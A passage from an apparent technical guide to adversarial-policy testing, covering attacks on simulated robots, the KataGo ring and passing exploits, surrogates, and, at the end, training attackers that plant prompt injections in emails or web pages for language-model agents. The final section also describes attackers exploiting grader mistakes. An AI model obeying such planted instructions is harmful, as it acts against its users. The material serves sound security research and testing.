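### The robot experiments of 2019

Gleave and colleagues tried this method on four games between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. Sumo Humans is a wrestling match between humanoids, and Sumo Ants is a wrestling match between four-legged robots. Each player observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. The targets were policies published by another research group, which had trained them by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3%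 as many.

In You Shall Not Pass, where the attacker plays the blocker, the best of five attackers achieved the 86% win rate mentioned earlier, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. This attacker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it. The attackers in Kick and Defend never stood up either.

The sumo results were weaker. A wrestler that falls loses, so the attacker in Sumo Humans learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the attacker. Against the other two targets, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won. These figures also depend on a rule change. The original game scored a fall before any contact as a tie, but Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss so that an attacker could win without touching its opponent.

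The method performed poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attack works better when the attacker controls more of what the target observes. The attacker's joint positions supplied 24 of the target's inputs in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants. This fits their explanation, but four-legged robots are also harder to topple, and two body types are too few to separate the causes.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would confuse these targets by running one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo games, so strange behaviour alone does not explain the attacker's success there. In Kick and Defend, the same two opponents won 30% to 50% of games, which makes a high win rate for the attacker less impressive in that game.

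They then hid the attacker from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value. The masked runner won 99% of games against the same attacker. As expected, masking hurt the runner against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The attacker had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, not by blocking well. A tester who can edit the observations given to a copy of the target can easily repeat this check.

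Finally, they trained the runner further against the attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new attacker used a different method, lying on the ground where the runner would trip over it, and also beat the original runner.

The 86% figure has not proved typical. Wu and colleagues ran the same method eight times on You Shall Not Pass, and the attackers averaged just over 50%. They attributed the difference to reinforcement learning's sensitivity to its starting conditions. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) report 51% for the method in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*. These results are compatible with the original because Gleave and colleagues reported their best attacker. One strong attacker is enough to prove a weakness, but the average run did hardly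 better than a normal opponent's 47%. A tester who stopped after one such run might have declared the target sound. If one run in five finds a strong attack, five runs will all miss it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and it takes 14 runs to bring that below 5%. Even the best attacker gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the target is.

### What later attackers add, and what access they need

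Later researchers changed the information the attacker receives, the reward it pursues, or its role in the game. The table lists what each version needs beyond the ability to play against the target. The last column shows whether an outsider could use the finished attacker, which matters for the report to the owner.

| Attacker | Extra needs during training | Extra needs when it attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
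| White-box | The target's internal state at every step | The same |
| Guided by an explanation method | The target's observations and actions | None |
| For games that are not zero-sum | The target's reward at every step | None |
| Neutral third party | The target's result and condition after each episode | None |
| With a reward written by a language model | The target's observations and actions, and a copy whose actions the tester can override | None |

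Casper and colleagues gave their white-box football attackers three kinds of internal information from the target: the probabilities it assigns to its next actions, its value estimate (how well it expects to do), and the activations of its network's final layer. The action probabilities help the attacker predict the target's next move. The value estimate helps because in a competitive game one side's prospects are roughly the negative of the other's, so the attacker does not have to learn its own estimate from scratch. At the end of training, all the white-box attackers were ahead of the black-box one. The two versions that saw the activations did best, so activations are probably the best choice for an owner's team that can log only one of the three.

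Wu and colleagues aimed for some of this benefit without opening the target. They noticed that PPO only teaches the attacker to win, and does not direct it towards the opponent's weaknesses. So they added a bonus for small changes in what the target sees that produce large changes in what it does:

bonus = ‖â_v − a_v‖ − ‖ô_v − o_v‖

Here o_v and a_v are the target's actual next observation and action, and ô_v and â_v are predictions of what they would have been if the attacker had acted differently. One network learns from recorded games to predict the target's next observation, and another learns to imitate the target's actions.

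The bonus counts for more at steps where the target's actions depend heavily on what it observes of the attacker. An explanation method identifies these steps by estimating how much each input contributed to the target network's output. The attackers won about 60% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with about 50% for Gleave and colleagues' method, and they reached the 50% mark after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. With a constant weight on the bonus, the win rate stayed at about 50%, and with random weights it fell to about 40%, so the gain seems to come from the timing. In a simulated game of Pong, the new method won all its games and the old one won 90%, so both were too close to the maximum for Pong to be a good test of the difference.

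### Other rewards and other roles

Gleave and colleagues assume a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but many games are not zero-sum. Suppose one move gives the attacker 3 points and the target 5, while another gives the attacker 1 point and reduces the target's score by 4. An attacker that maximizes only its own points chooses the first move, which helps the target.

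Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore train the attacker to maximise the difference V_α(s) − V_v(s) between its own expected return and the target's. In the example, the first move scores −2 and the second +5. The attacker can estimate both values from its own observations, without the target's, but it must know the target's reward at every step. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for instance, the attacker could work out this reward from the units each side destroys and the resources it collects. In a strictly zero-sum game, the method gives the same result as the older method.

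The difference was greatest in StarCraft II, where their attacker won 98% of games and the older method's attacker won 31%. The kind of weakness their attacker had found is less clear. When Guo and colleagues hid the attacker from the target, the target's share of wins and ties rose only from 2% to 24%. In You Shall Not Pass, hiding the attacker raised that share from 26% to 98%. Some of the StarCraft result may therefore come from generally strong play, or from the difficulty of playing that game blind.

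In Sumo Ants, the attacker exploited a gap in the rules. If a player left the arena before touching its opponent, the match was a draw, so the attacker learned to jump off. It won or drew about 88% of its matches this way. A tester should report such a result as a flaw in the game, because training the target better would have done little to prevent it.

In cooperative tasks, a partner that refuses to help can make almost any policy fail, so such a failure is not evidence of a flaw in the policy. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) still trains the attacker to minimise a fixed target's score, but requires its behaviour to be a best response to some other policy, which can be chosen freely during training. This rules out sabotage that would make no sense with any partner.

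An attacker can be a bystander with no part in the target's task, such as another car on the road. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained attackers of this kind in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems*. Every agent outside the attacking team stays fixed, so the problem still reduces to a one-sided one, with a team in place of the single attacker. Because a bystander has no score of its own and cannot see the target's reward, Peng and colleagues reward it for damaging the target and delaying its task, two common routes to failure, and set the weight of each by hand.

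The bystanders see only their own surroundings and learn how the targets fared only after the episode ends. Another network estimates a reward for each step from the bystanders' partial view, and is trained to make these estimates add up to the final result. With these estimates, training on one StarCraft map took 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million for a traditional reward model.

The attack cut one eight-unit StarCraft team's win rate from 95% to 8%. With three attacking cars added, the success rate of three target cars on a simulated highway fell from 100% to 12%, and that of a single target car at an intersection fell from 72% to 28%. Three extra cars may disrupt traffic without any training, so a tester who copies this design should also test with untrained bystanders, as Gleave and colleagues did with motionless opponents. A target boxed in by other cars will fail whatever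 its policy, so the driving results also need the checks described in the section on vehicles.

Jiang and colleagues use a language model to write the attacker's reward. They give GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a description of the game and its variables, and it proposes four reward functions. The researchers train an attacker briefly on each one. A second instance of the model compares the results and picks the best, which guides the next four proposals. Four rounds, using 32 calls to the model, were enough.

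Jiang and colleagues next train a separate policy to find critical states, where replacing the target's action with a random one hurts the target most. The attacker then receives extra reward for disturbing the target in those states. In You Shall Not Pass, random actions in the critical states raised the target's failure rate from 52% to 79%, while the same number in randomly chosen states raised it only to 57%. They describe their attack as black-box, but finding the critical states requires a copy of the target whose actions the tester can override.

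They compared their attackers with the two older methods in six simulated tasks:

| Task | Gleave and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Language-model reward | With critical states added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Merging onto a highway | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
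| Leaving a highway | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Cutting in from a ramp | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

Most of the improvement over Guo and colleagues' method comes from the new rewards, with critical states adding 3 to 7 percentage points. But a higher success rate does not always mean that the attacker found a deeper flaw. In sumo, the final reward function encouraged the attacker to stand upright, control the ring and unbalance its opponent, which would also train a good ordinary wrestler. The masking test would help show how much of the attacker's success depends on a weakness in the target.

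### Attackers that alter inputs or outputs

The one-player reduction also applies when the attacker can tamper with the target's observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proves that, for a fixed policy, there is an optimal attacker of this type, which minimizes the target's reward. In practice, a neural network learns to approximate this attacker.

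Such an attacker needs a size limit, or it could simply replace the observation with nonsense. For PA-AD, the learned attack mentioned earlier, *CIVA* gives the limit on each disturbance δₜ as

‖δₜ‖_∞ ≤ ε

No single input may change by more than ε. If the attacker exceeds this limit, the training program brings the disturbance back within it. One ε rarely suits a robot whose sensors measure different quantities, so the tester should set a separate limit for each sensor, for example based on its normal measurement noise.

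In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020), the attacker altered the target's outputs, as an intruder with access to a machine's motor controls might. The attackers tried to steer a simulated vehicle to the wrong destination. This is harder than misleading the target with false observations, because the target still sees correctly and can correct its course at the next step.

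In the simpler of the two tasks, attackers that saw only the target's actions and the distance to the wrong destination reached it about 11 times per episode. Attackers that also saw the target's sensor readings reached it about 6 times. The results varied widely between runs, but they are a useful contrast to the white-box football results. Extra information also gives the attacker's network more to learn, and it may not help if training is limited.

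### Training on a surrogate

When queries to the target are limited, the tester can train against a surrogate instead. To build this imitation, the tester records pairs of observations and actions, (oᵢ, aᵢ), while the target works normally, then trains a network F to reproduce the actions. If the actions are continuous quantities such as joint forces, training minimises

Σ ‖F(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

When the target chooses among separate actions, such as moves in a board game, training raises the probability that the surrogate F gives to each recorded action. The tester has full access to F, including its gradients, and can query it without limit. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the standard next step, which is to run a white-box attack on F and apply the result to the real target. The survey by Schott and colleagues describes a variation, Robust Sarsa, which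 uses recorded behaviour to estimate how the target's expected future reward depends on its actions, and bases the attack on that estimate.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) builds its surrogate from demonstrations of safe behaviour and prepares the whole attack without querying the target. An outsider with similar recordings could do the same, so a cap on queries does not rule out this kind of attack.

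Attacks on observations often carry over from one policy to another. Huang and colleagues found that disturbances prepared for one Atari policy also interfered with policies trained on the same game with different episodes or a different training algorithm. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Brown, 2025) tested robot-arm policies that had learned from demonstrations. Attacks prepared on one type of policy cut the success of other types by up to 88%, 99% and 100% in three tasks. These figures are the largest drops observed, not the average a tester should expect.

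*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) describes a simple test for a given surrogate. The tester looks for a disturbance that changes the surrogate's action, shows the same disturbed observation to the real target, and counts how often the target's action changes too.

An attacker that acts in the environment has a harder task because its plan has to work over a whole episode. If the surrogate agrees with the target on 99% of steps and the errors are independent, the two will agree throughout a 200-step episode only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). After the first disagreement, the real game may reach a situation the attacker never encountered in training.

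Training the attacker can make the mismatch between the surrogate and the target worse. The recordings show the target facing ordinary opponents, so the surrogate is accurate mainly in those situations. The attacker earns its reward by finding situations where the surrogate fails, and these are often ones missing from the surrogate's training data. It may therefore learn to exploit mistakes that the target does not make. If the attack then fails against the target, that is no evidence that the target is safe, because the surrogate may never have copied the target's real weakness.

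How well an attacker transfers to other targets also depends on what it exploits. Guo and colleagues found that attackers that used a gap in a game's rules transferred better than those that confused the target with odd movements, although the study varied only training settings and starting conditions. The rules are the same for every target, but a target's reaction to odd movements depends on its particular weights. For a similar reason, Lee and colleagues expect their attackers to stop working well if the owner substantially retrains the target. The surrogate should therefore be built from recordings of the version under test.

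Wu and colleagues avoid much of the problem by updating their imitation of the target throughout training with new games between the attacker and the real target. Wins and losses also come from the real target, and the imitation only helps calculate the bonus. An inaccurate imitation may slow training, but the attacker cannot win just by exploiting its errors.

A tester with few queries can use part of this approach. The attacker trains on the surrogate for a while, then plays a small batch of episodes against the real target. The tester adds those episodes to the recordings, retrains the surrogate and repeats the process. The new data then comes from the situations the attacker is trying to create, where the surrogate is most likely to be wrong. The tester should also reserve some queries at the start for measuring the final success rate, which requires episodes against the real target.

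## Attacking a policy that plans ahead: the Go program KataGo

The robot policies in the last section turn each observation directly into an action. KataGo, the strongest Go program the public could download in 2022, normally simulates thousands of possible continuations before each move, so an attacker needs a trap that those simulations miss. Wang and colleagues found two such traps by giving their attacker its own search and changing how that search predicts the opponent's replies.

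### Go and tree search

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules in these tests, players score one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in a region that borders only their stones. White receives 6.5 extra points for moving second.

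KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. For any position, the *policy output* gives each move a probability, and the *value output* estimates the chance of winning. *Monte Carlo tree search* uses both to build a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each search step starts from the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position the tree does not yet contain. At KataGo's own turns, the walk takes the move c with the highest

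V̄(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here x is the position before the move, and V̄(c) is the average estimated value of the positions already examined after c. π(c) is the policy output's probability for c, S(x) and S(c) are the numbers of positions in the tree from x and from c onward, and α is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high policy probability but have hardly been searched.

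Suppose α is 1 and S(x) is 101. Move A has an average value of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 60 positions behind it, so it scores 0.60 + 0.5 × 10/61 ≈ 0.68. Move B has a lower average value of 0.55 and a probability of 0.3, but only 9 positions behind it, so it scores 0.55 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.85. The search therefore explores B next. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same formula with the signs reversed to pick the reply that looks worst for KataGo. When the steps run out, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

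KataGo learns by self-play, like DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero. Its policy output learns to match the moves that the search chooses, and its value output learns to predict the winner. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without any search plays like a top-100 European player. It becomes stronger than the best humans at about 128 search steps per move and is far stronger than them at 4,096.

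### Searching with the target's own network

Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent evaluates positions as the searcher does. That is correct in self-play, but it would stop an attacker from planning a trap. If a trap has one escape, and the target's network gives that move a probability of only 2%, an ordinary search would still concentrate on the escape, because that reply hurts the attacker most, and would reject the trap. To choose the trap, the attacker needs to know that this target will miss the escape 98 times in 100.

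Wang and colleagues therefore used an *adversarial* tree search, which samples the target's moves from the probabilities given by the target's own network. At the attacker's turns, the search uses the formula above with the attacker's network. That network is trained only on positions where the attacker is to move. The search also leaves positions where the target is to move out of its averages and counts, unless the game has ended there.

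The attacker needs grey-box access because this method queries the target's network on positions that have not occurred in the game and may never occur. It also does so during the match, so a report on such an attack should say that the attacker had a copy of the network while it played. A tester without a copy would need a surrogate, and Wang and colleagues expect that building one would take more than the tens of millions of steps that other researchers needed for simulated robots.

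Drawing replies from the policy output models KataGo exactly only when KataGo plays without search. With search, KataGo sometimes plays a different move from the one its policy output ranks highest, so the faster *sampling* version underestimates it. A *full simulation* avoids this error by running KataGo's entire search at each of the target's turns, but this multiplies the computation by the target's search budget. With 600 search steps for the attacker and 4,096 for the target, one move would take about 2.5 million steps.

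The accurate model helps some attackers more than others. One attacker was trained only against KataGo without search. Against a version with 8 search steps a move, it won 15% of games with sampling and 88% with full simulation. The team's strongest attacker had trained against versions that searched, and full simulation gave it no advantage in tests with up to 128 search steps a move.

A useful compromise is to simulate only part of the target's search. In 50 games against KataGo with a million search steps a move, the strongest attacker lost nine, and in five of those it had thrown away a winning position. The researchers replayed those five positions with partial simulation. Simulating 100 steps found the winning move in three of them, though the hardest needed 100,000. At 100 steps, the simulation adds about 60,000 steps a move, compared with the million the target uses. A tester can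 reasonably train with sampling and keep partial simulation for the final matches. Giving the attacker more search is less promising, since its results did not improve beyond 600 steps a move.

### Why the attacker starts with weak opponents

The attacker's network began with random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have required white-box access and might simply have produced a stronger Go player. A random start encourages the attacker to explore odd strategies, but a random player loses every game against full-strength KataGo. If it always loses, the attacker cannot learn from the results which moves were better. KataGo's training method reduces this problem slightly, because the attacker's network also learns to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, and it can learn those from lost games.

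Wang and colleagues used a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly difficult targets, so that the attacker could win some games. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, which are networks saved throughout its training, and these supply weaker opponents. Changing the search budget also adjusts the difficulty.

The curriculum for the first attack had six checkpoints, all playing without search. The earliest came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the attacker moved on whenever it won more than half its games. The second attack needed 28 stages. The first 11 ran from a very early checkpoint to the strongest network, again without search. In the remaining stages, the strongest network used search, doubling from 2 steps per move to 131,072. The attacker had to win 75% of its games to advance through these stages.

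An attack that beat the earliest checkpoint did not work against later ones, so the attacker had to learn more than one exploit. A Go expert on the team reviewed sampled games to see how the attacker's play changed. Early wins followed no clear pattern. After about 220 million training steps, the attacker was getting KataGo to build large groups with few liberties. From about 270 million steps, it mostly used the ring-shaped trap described below. Near the end of training, its traps took more moves to close, which made them harder for a deep search to detect.

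*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that the attacker won over 95% of games against KataGo without search after 200 million training steps, and needed another 300 million to win reliably against KataGo with 4,096 search steps a move. Progress was not steady. One of the researchers recalls in the paper's online discussion that the team considered cancelling the second run. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the win rate jumped. A flat training curve is therefore poor evidence that a target is sound. It is better to fix the computing budget before the run starts and state it in the report, so that the system's owner knows how hard the tester looked.

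Most of the computing power used to train the attacker goes to running the target's search. The second attacker played about a million games, less than 2% of the number in KataGo's training, but used 14% as much computing power as that training did.

### The passing attack

The first attack won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 data-centre graphics processor, which is 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

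The attacker secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and scatters a few stones inside KataGo's area. Then the attacker passes. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer rules, an empty region that borders stones of both colours counts for neither side. The scattered stones therefore cancel most of KataGo's territory, and the attacker wins with its corner. KataGo could have captured those stones by playing on. KataGo won three games in a sample of 250, although after its last move its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and, on average, predicted a win by about 134 points.

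Some Go players did not accept this as a real defeat. One objection, raised in the online discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, is that KataGo would have won under the rules humans use, where players agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo's network receives the rules as an input and had trained on the rules used in these games, and that they had switched off the optional features that make it pass more like a human, so KataGo lost under the rules it was set to follow. Gleave and colleagues add that its safety under human rules is largely luck.

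The reply establishes that the flaw is real, but the flaw matters little in practice. It does not affect people who play by human rules, and the attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 search steps a move. Some much simpler opponents also did well against KataGo when it played without search. One that placed stones at random near the edge won 45% of its games as White. These opponents usually won because White gets 6.5 extra points, and they almost never won as Black. The trained attacker won with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

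The researchers then patched KataGo by hand so that it could pass only when passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, whose general strength was almost unchanged. But the patch created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is to pass, which the patched program could not do. Another attacker, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched program but lost to the original. Anyone who trains an attacker against a patched target should therefore also test it against the original.

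### The cyclic attack

Training from scratch against the patched program produced the second attacker. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 search steps a move. It did slightly better against the original, so it was not exploiting the patch. The results against the original were:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
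| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are less certain. With only 50 games, a 72% result is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 83%. To finish those games in reasonable time, the researchers ran many parts of KataGo's search in parallel, which somewhat weakens its play for a given number of steps. Even so, ten million steps can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so few users could protect themselves by making KataGo search more.

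In a typical game that the team's expert analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning exceeded 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began building a small group that looked doomed, and KataGo's stones gradually surrounded it, forming a connected ring. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved it with simple moves until move 189, when the ring could no longer escape and the game was lost. According to the expert, even someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving moves. In games like this, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

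KataGo misjudges how safe a ring-shaped group is. Its developer, David Wu, has suggested that the error comes from how the network counts a group's liberties, which requires passing information from stone to stone. In a line or a branching shape, each liberty is counted once, but around a ring the information can return to where it started, and the network may have no way to detect that it has already counted those liberties. A ring with five liberties might then register as having ten or fifteen and look almost impossible to capture. Large rings are very rare in normal games, so self-play would hardly ever have penalised the error.

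Some evidence supports this explanation. When Wang and colleagues broke the ring in a position by changing the colour of one or two stones, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the state of the game was almost the same. The same few parts of the network reacted strongly each time, and those parts also differed most in a later version that had trained on ring positions. This shows that the ring itself matters, but it doesn't prove that the network counts liberties twice.

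One possible cause of KataGo's weakness was its *convolutional* design, in which each layer of the network combines information only from nearby points. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tests this with a Go program built on a *transformer*, a design that can relate distant points directly. After further training against the new program, the attacker won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 search steps a move, so convolution alone cannot explain the weakness. Self-play is a likely remaining cause, according to the paper.

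More search helps in individual positions. The team's expert picked ten positions where KataGo, using 1,600 search steps, had missed its last chance to save the game. With 500,000 steps, it found a winning move in eight or nine of them, depending on how you count an inconclusive choice. But an attacker trained against deeper search sets traps that are harder to detect. In five positions from games KataGo had lost while searching a million steps per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion steps.

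The strongest version of this attacker took about 2,223 V100-days to train, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Fifty V100 processors would need about 44 days. An earlier version, trained with little more than half as much compute as the strongest one, won 94% of games at 4,096 steps. A tester who only has to prove that a weakness exists could stop training at that point.

### Other programs, and a human attacker

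Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These low rates still matter because even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The attacker was at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, and so mispredicted its new opponents' moves.

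A low transfer rate can mean that the other program lacks the weakness, or that the attacker cannot steer the game to a position that exposes it. An experienced Go player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* favours the second explanation. The player says that the Go programs all misjudge the same final positions but differ in which of several good moves they choose on the way. The attacker has learned KataGo's habits and leaves openings that KataGo won't use, but a different program may happen to use one.

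The human results support this view. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its method without a computer. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 search steps a move. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 steps, while the trained attacker won 6.1% at up to 40,000 steps. Nine games is a small sample and the search budgets differ, but the gap is large. Other players have since used the method against other programs, including Sai and FineArt.

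Pelrine also played JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the online Go server KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. He lost the other game despite capturing the ring, because the bot had enough points elsewhere. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would practically never lose.

This may be the study's most worrying result for a security researcher. The attack took millions of queries to discover, but a person who understands it can use it without making any more. A query cap on a closed system cannot prevent this if the attacker can study a similar open-source system. A test report should therefore include a person's attempt to describe the trained attacker's method in words and then carry it out by hand.

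### Before testing someone else's bot

JBXKata005 belonged to someone with no connection to Wang and colleagues, who do not say whether they asked the operator before playing it. The operator of a public bot invites people to play it, and fifteen games played by hand put no strain on a server. A tester who plans to do the same should still settle several points beforehand.

The operator's permission does not override the server's rules on automated play or help from a computer. A person who plays from memory may comply with rules that a trained attacker would break. Unrated games are better because defeats in rated games will lower the bot's rank, which other players use to choose opponents. The tester and the operator should also agree on whether the report will name the bot.

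On a server where others can watch games or download the records, the first win may reveal the method to everyone before the program's developer can respond. The tester should find out who can see the games and, if necessary, use a private room or wait.

A private copy would avoid these problems, but this bot used a custom set-up, and the researchers wanted to see whether the attack worked on a system they had not configured. To let others test the attacker, the team put it on KGS under its own name for a month. It played over 2,300 games against people who had chosen to play it, and ranked at about novice level.

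### Are Go programs unusually weak?

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A single misjudged group can decide a game of Go, whereas many other systems can recover from one mistake. Go programs also had known blind spots before this study, such as *ladders*, long forced chases across the board that beginners learn early. KataGo's developer had to add a hand-written module to deal with them. Every program in the study also learned in much the same way, so the transfer results may reflect only that training method.

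The researchers say they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It is superhuman by a wide margin, whereas the simulated robots in earlier studies were not. It trains entirely by playing against an opponent, so its average play should be a better guide to its worst-case play than in other settings. It also uses search to check its moves. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* adds that an attacker in Go is restricted to a limited set of legal moves each turn. Improving defence in Go also need not weaken ordinary play, whereas in image recognition it can reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

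These were good reasons to expect Go programs to be robust, and they make the failure more surprising, but they do not show how often other kinds of system fail. The researcher who described the near-cancelled run says that, before the experiment, about half the people he consulted thought such a weakness extremely unlikely, while the other half thought it too obvious to be worth demonstrating.

Independent evidence is limited. At about the same time, a DeepMind team led by Finbarr Timbers used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero that, like KataGo, was trained by self-play to play Go. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 search steps a move. Gleave and colleagues regard the two results together as strong evidence that AlphaZero-style training is inherently vulnerable. A commenter on their article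 questioned whether the two exploits were really different, because an early version of the DeepMind paper described an error about passing at the end of the game.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 as a playing partner and to analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Years of heavy use by experts are therefore weak evidence that a learned policy has no simple flaw, since experts may seldom create the positions that would expose it. Wang and colleagues recommend trying the same attack on strong programs in other games and settings to find out whether other kinds of system are as fragile.

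## Attacking language-model agents

The attacker that played KataGo chose each move from at most 361 points and a pass. An attacker that writes text for a language-model agent has practically unlimited choices, and at first nearly all of them fail. Much of the research on training such attackers is therefore about how to find enough early successes to learn from, a problem the Go researchers also faced.

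### Why a language-model agent is a learned policy

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. An agent connects the model to tools such as a browser or a mailbox and lets it work in a loop. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe such an agent in the same terms as any other policy. At step t it has a context

H_t = (d, u, a₁, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

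where d is the developer's standing instructions and u is the user's task. Each a is an earlier action, and each o is what a tool returned. The agent draws its next action from π(a_t | H_t). An action consists of text and usually a tool call, such as opening a page or sending an email. The episode ends when the agent acts without calling a tool.

Developers train the model partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing tasks. *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), explains that developers also use reinforcement learning for safety, rewarding the model for handling malicious inputs properly. As with Cart Pole, this training raises the average reward over the training tasks but can leave rare failures in place. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so the tester can treat the agent as a frozen target.

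The attacker controls part of one observation, such as the body of an email or a comment on a web page. This is similar in form to the altered Atari images described earlier, but the attacker does not have to break into the target's input channel, because anyone who can email the user can write to it.

Prompt injection differs from a *jailbreak*, in which the user asks for something harmful and the model only has to refuse. An agent facing an injection, as He and colleagues point out, has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the page to finish the user's task. An agent that gives up whenever a page looks suspicious will resist most attacks but be of little use. A tester should therefore record both whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed its task.

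The attacker's episode is usually much shorter than in Go. The attacker receives a goal, a description of the user's task and the place where its text will appear, and it writes one text. The target may then take dozens of steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it reached its goal.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Someone testing a language-model agent has to define what counts as a successful attack, whereas in Go the rules determine who has won. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is difficult for prompt injection because an injection can aim at any behaviour the user did not want, so no single automatic grader covers all the possible goals.

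The most reliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded is to check what changed in the environment. In the sample agreement for the email assistant, the attack succeeds if the planted file arrives at the test address. AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, uses this kind of check, so an attack counts only if the target chooses the right tool and fills in the right recipient or amount. InjecAgent, an older benchmark, tests only a single decision.

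In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained attackers on both InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, a single attempt succeeded 95% of the time on InjecAgent and 24% of the time on AgentDojo. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a tester who measured only the agent's first decision could greatly overstate the danger.

A program cannot check whether an attack has achieved some goals, such as making the agent give the user misleading advice. For these goals, the tester can have another language model judge the agent's answer against written criteria. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used this method against plain language models without tools in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. Their attacker received a low reward for output from which no attack could be extracted, slightly more for a well-formed attack that failed,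 and a high reward for success. These rewards teach the attacker the format quickly, but once all its attempts are well formed, every failure earns the same reward.

An attacker trained on a judge's verdicts can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore measured success on new kinds of goal with detectors that were not used in training. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the target had instructions not to use Unicode symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the answer as a violation. The tester should read a sample of the successful episodes before treating the success rate as a finding.

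### Learning from groups of attempts

The attackers in *PISmith* use a variant of the training loop described earlier, called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). Where PPO uses a second network's value estimate, GRPO uses the average result of a group of attempts at the same task. The attacker writes K different texts, each text gets a reward rᵢ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the advantage of text i is

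Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

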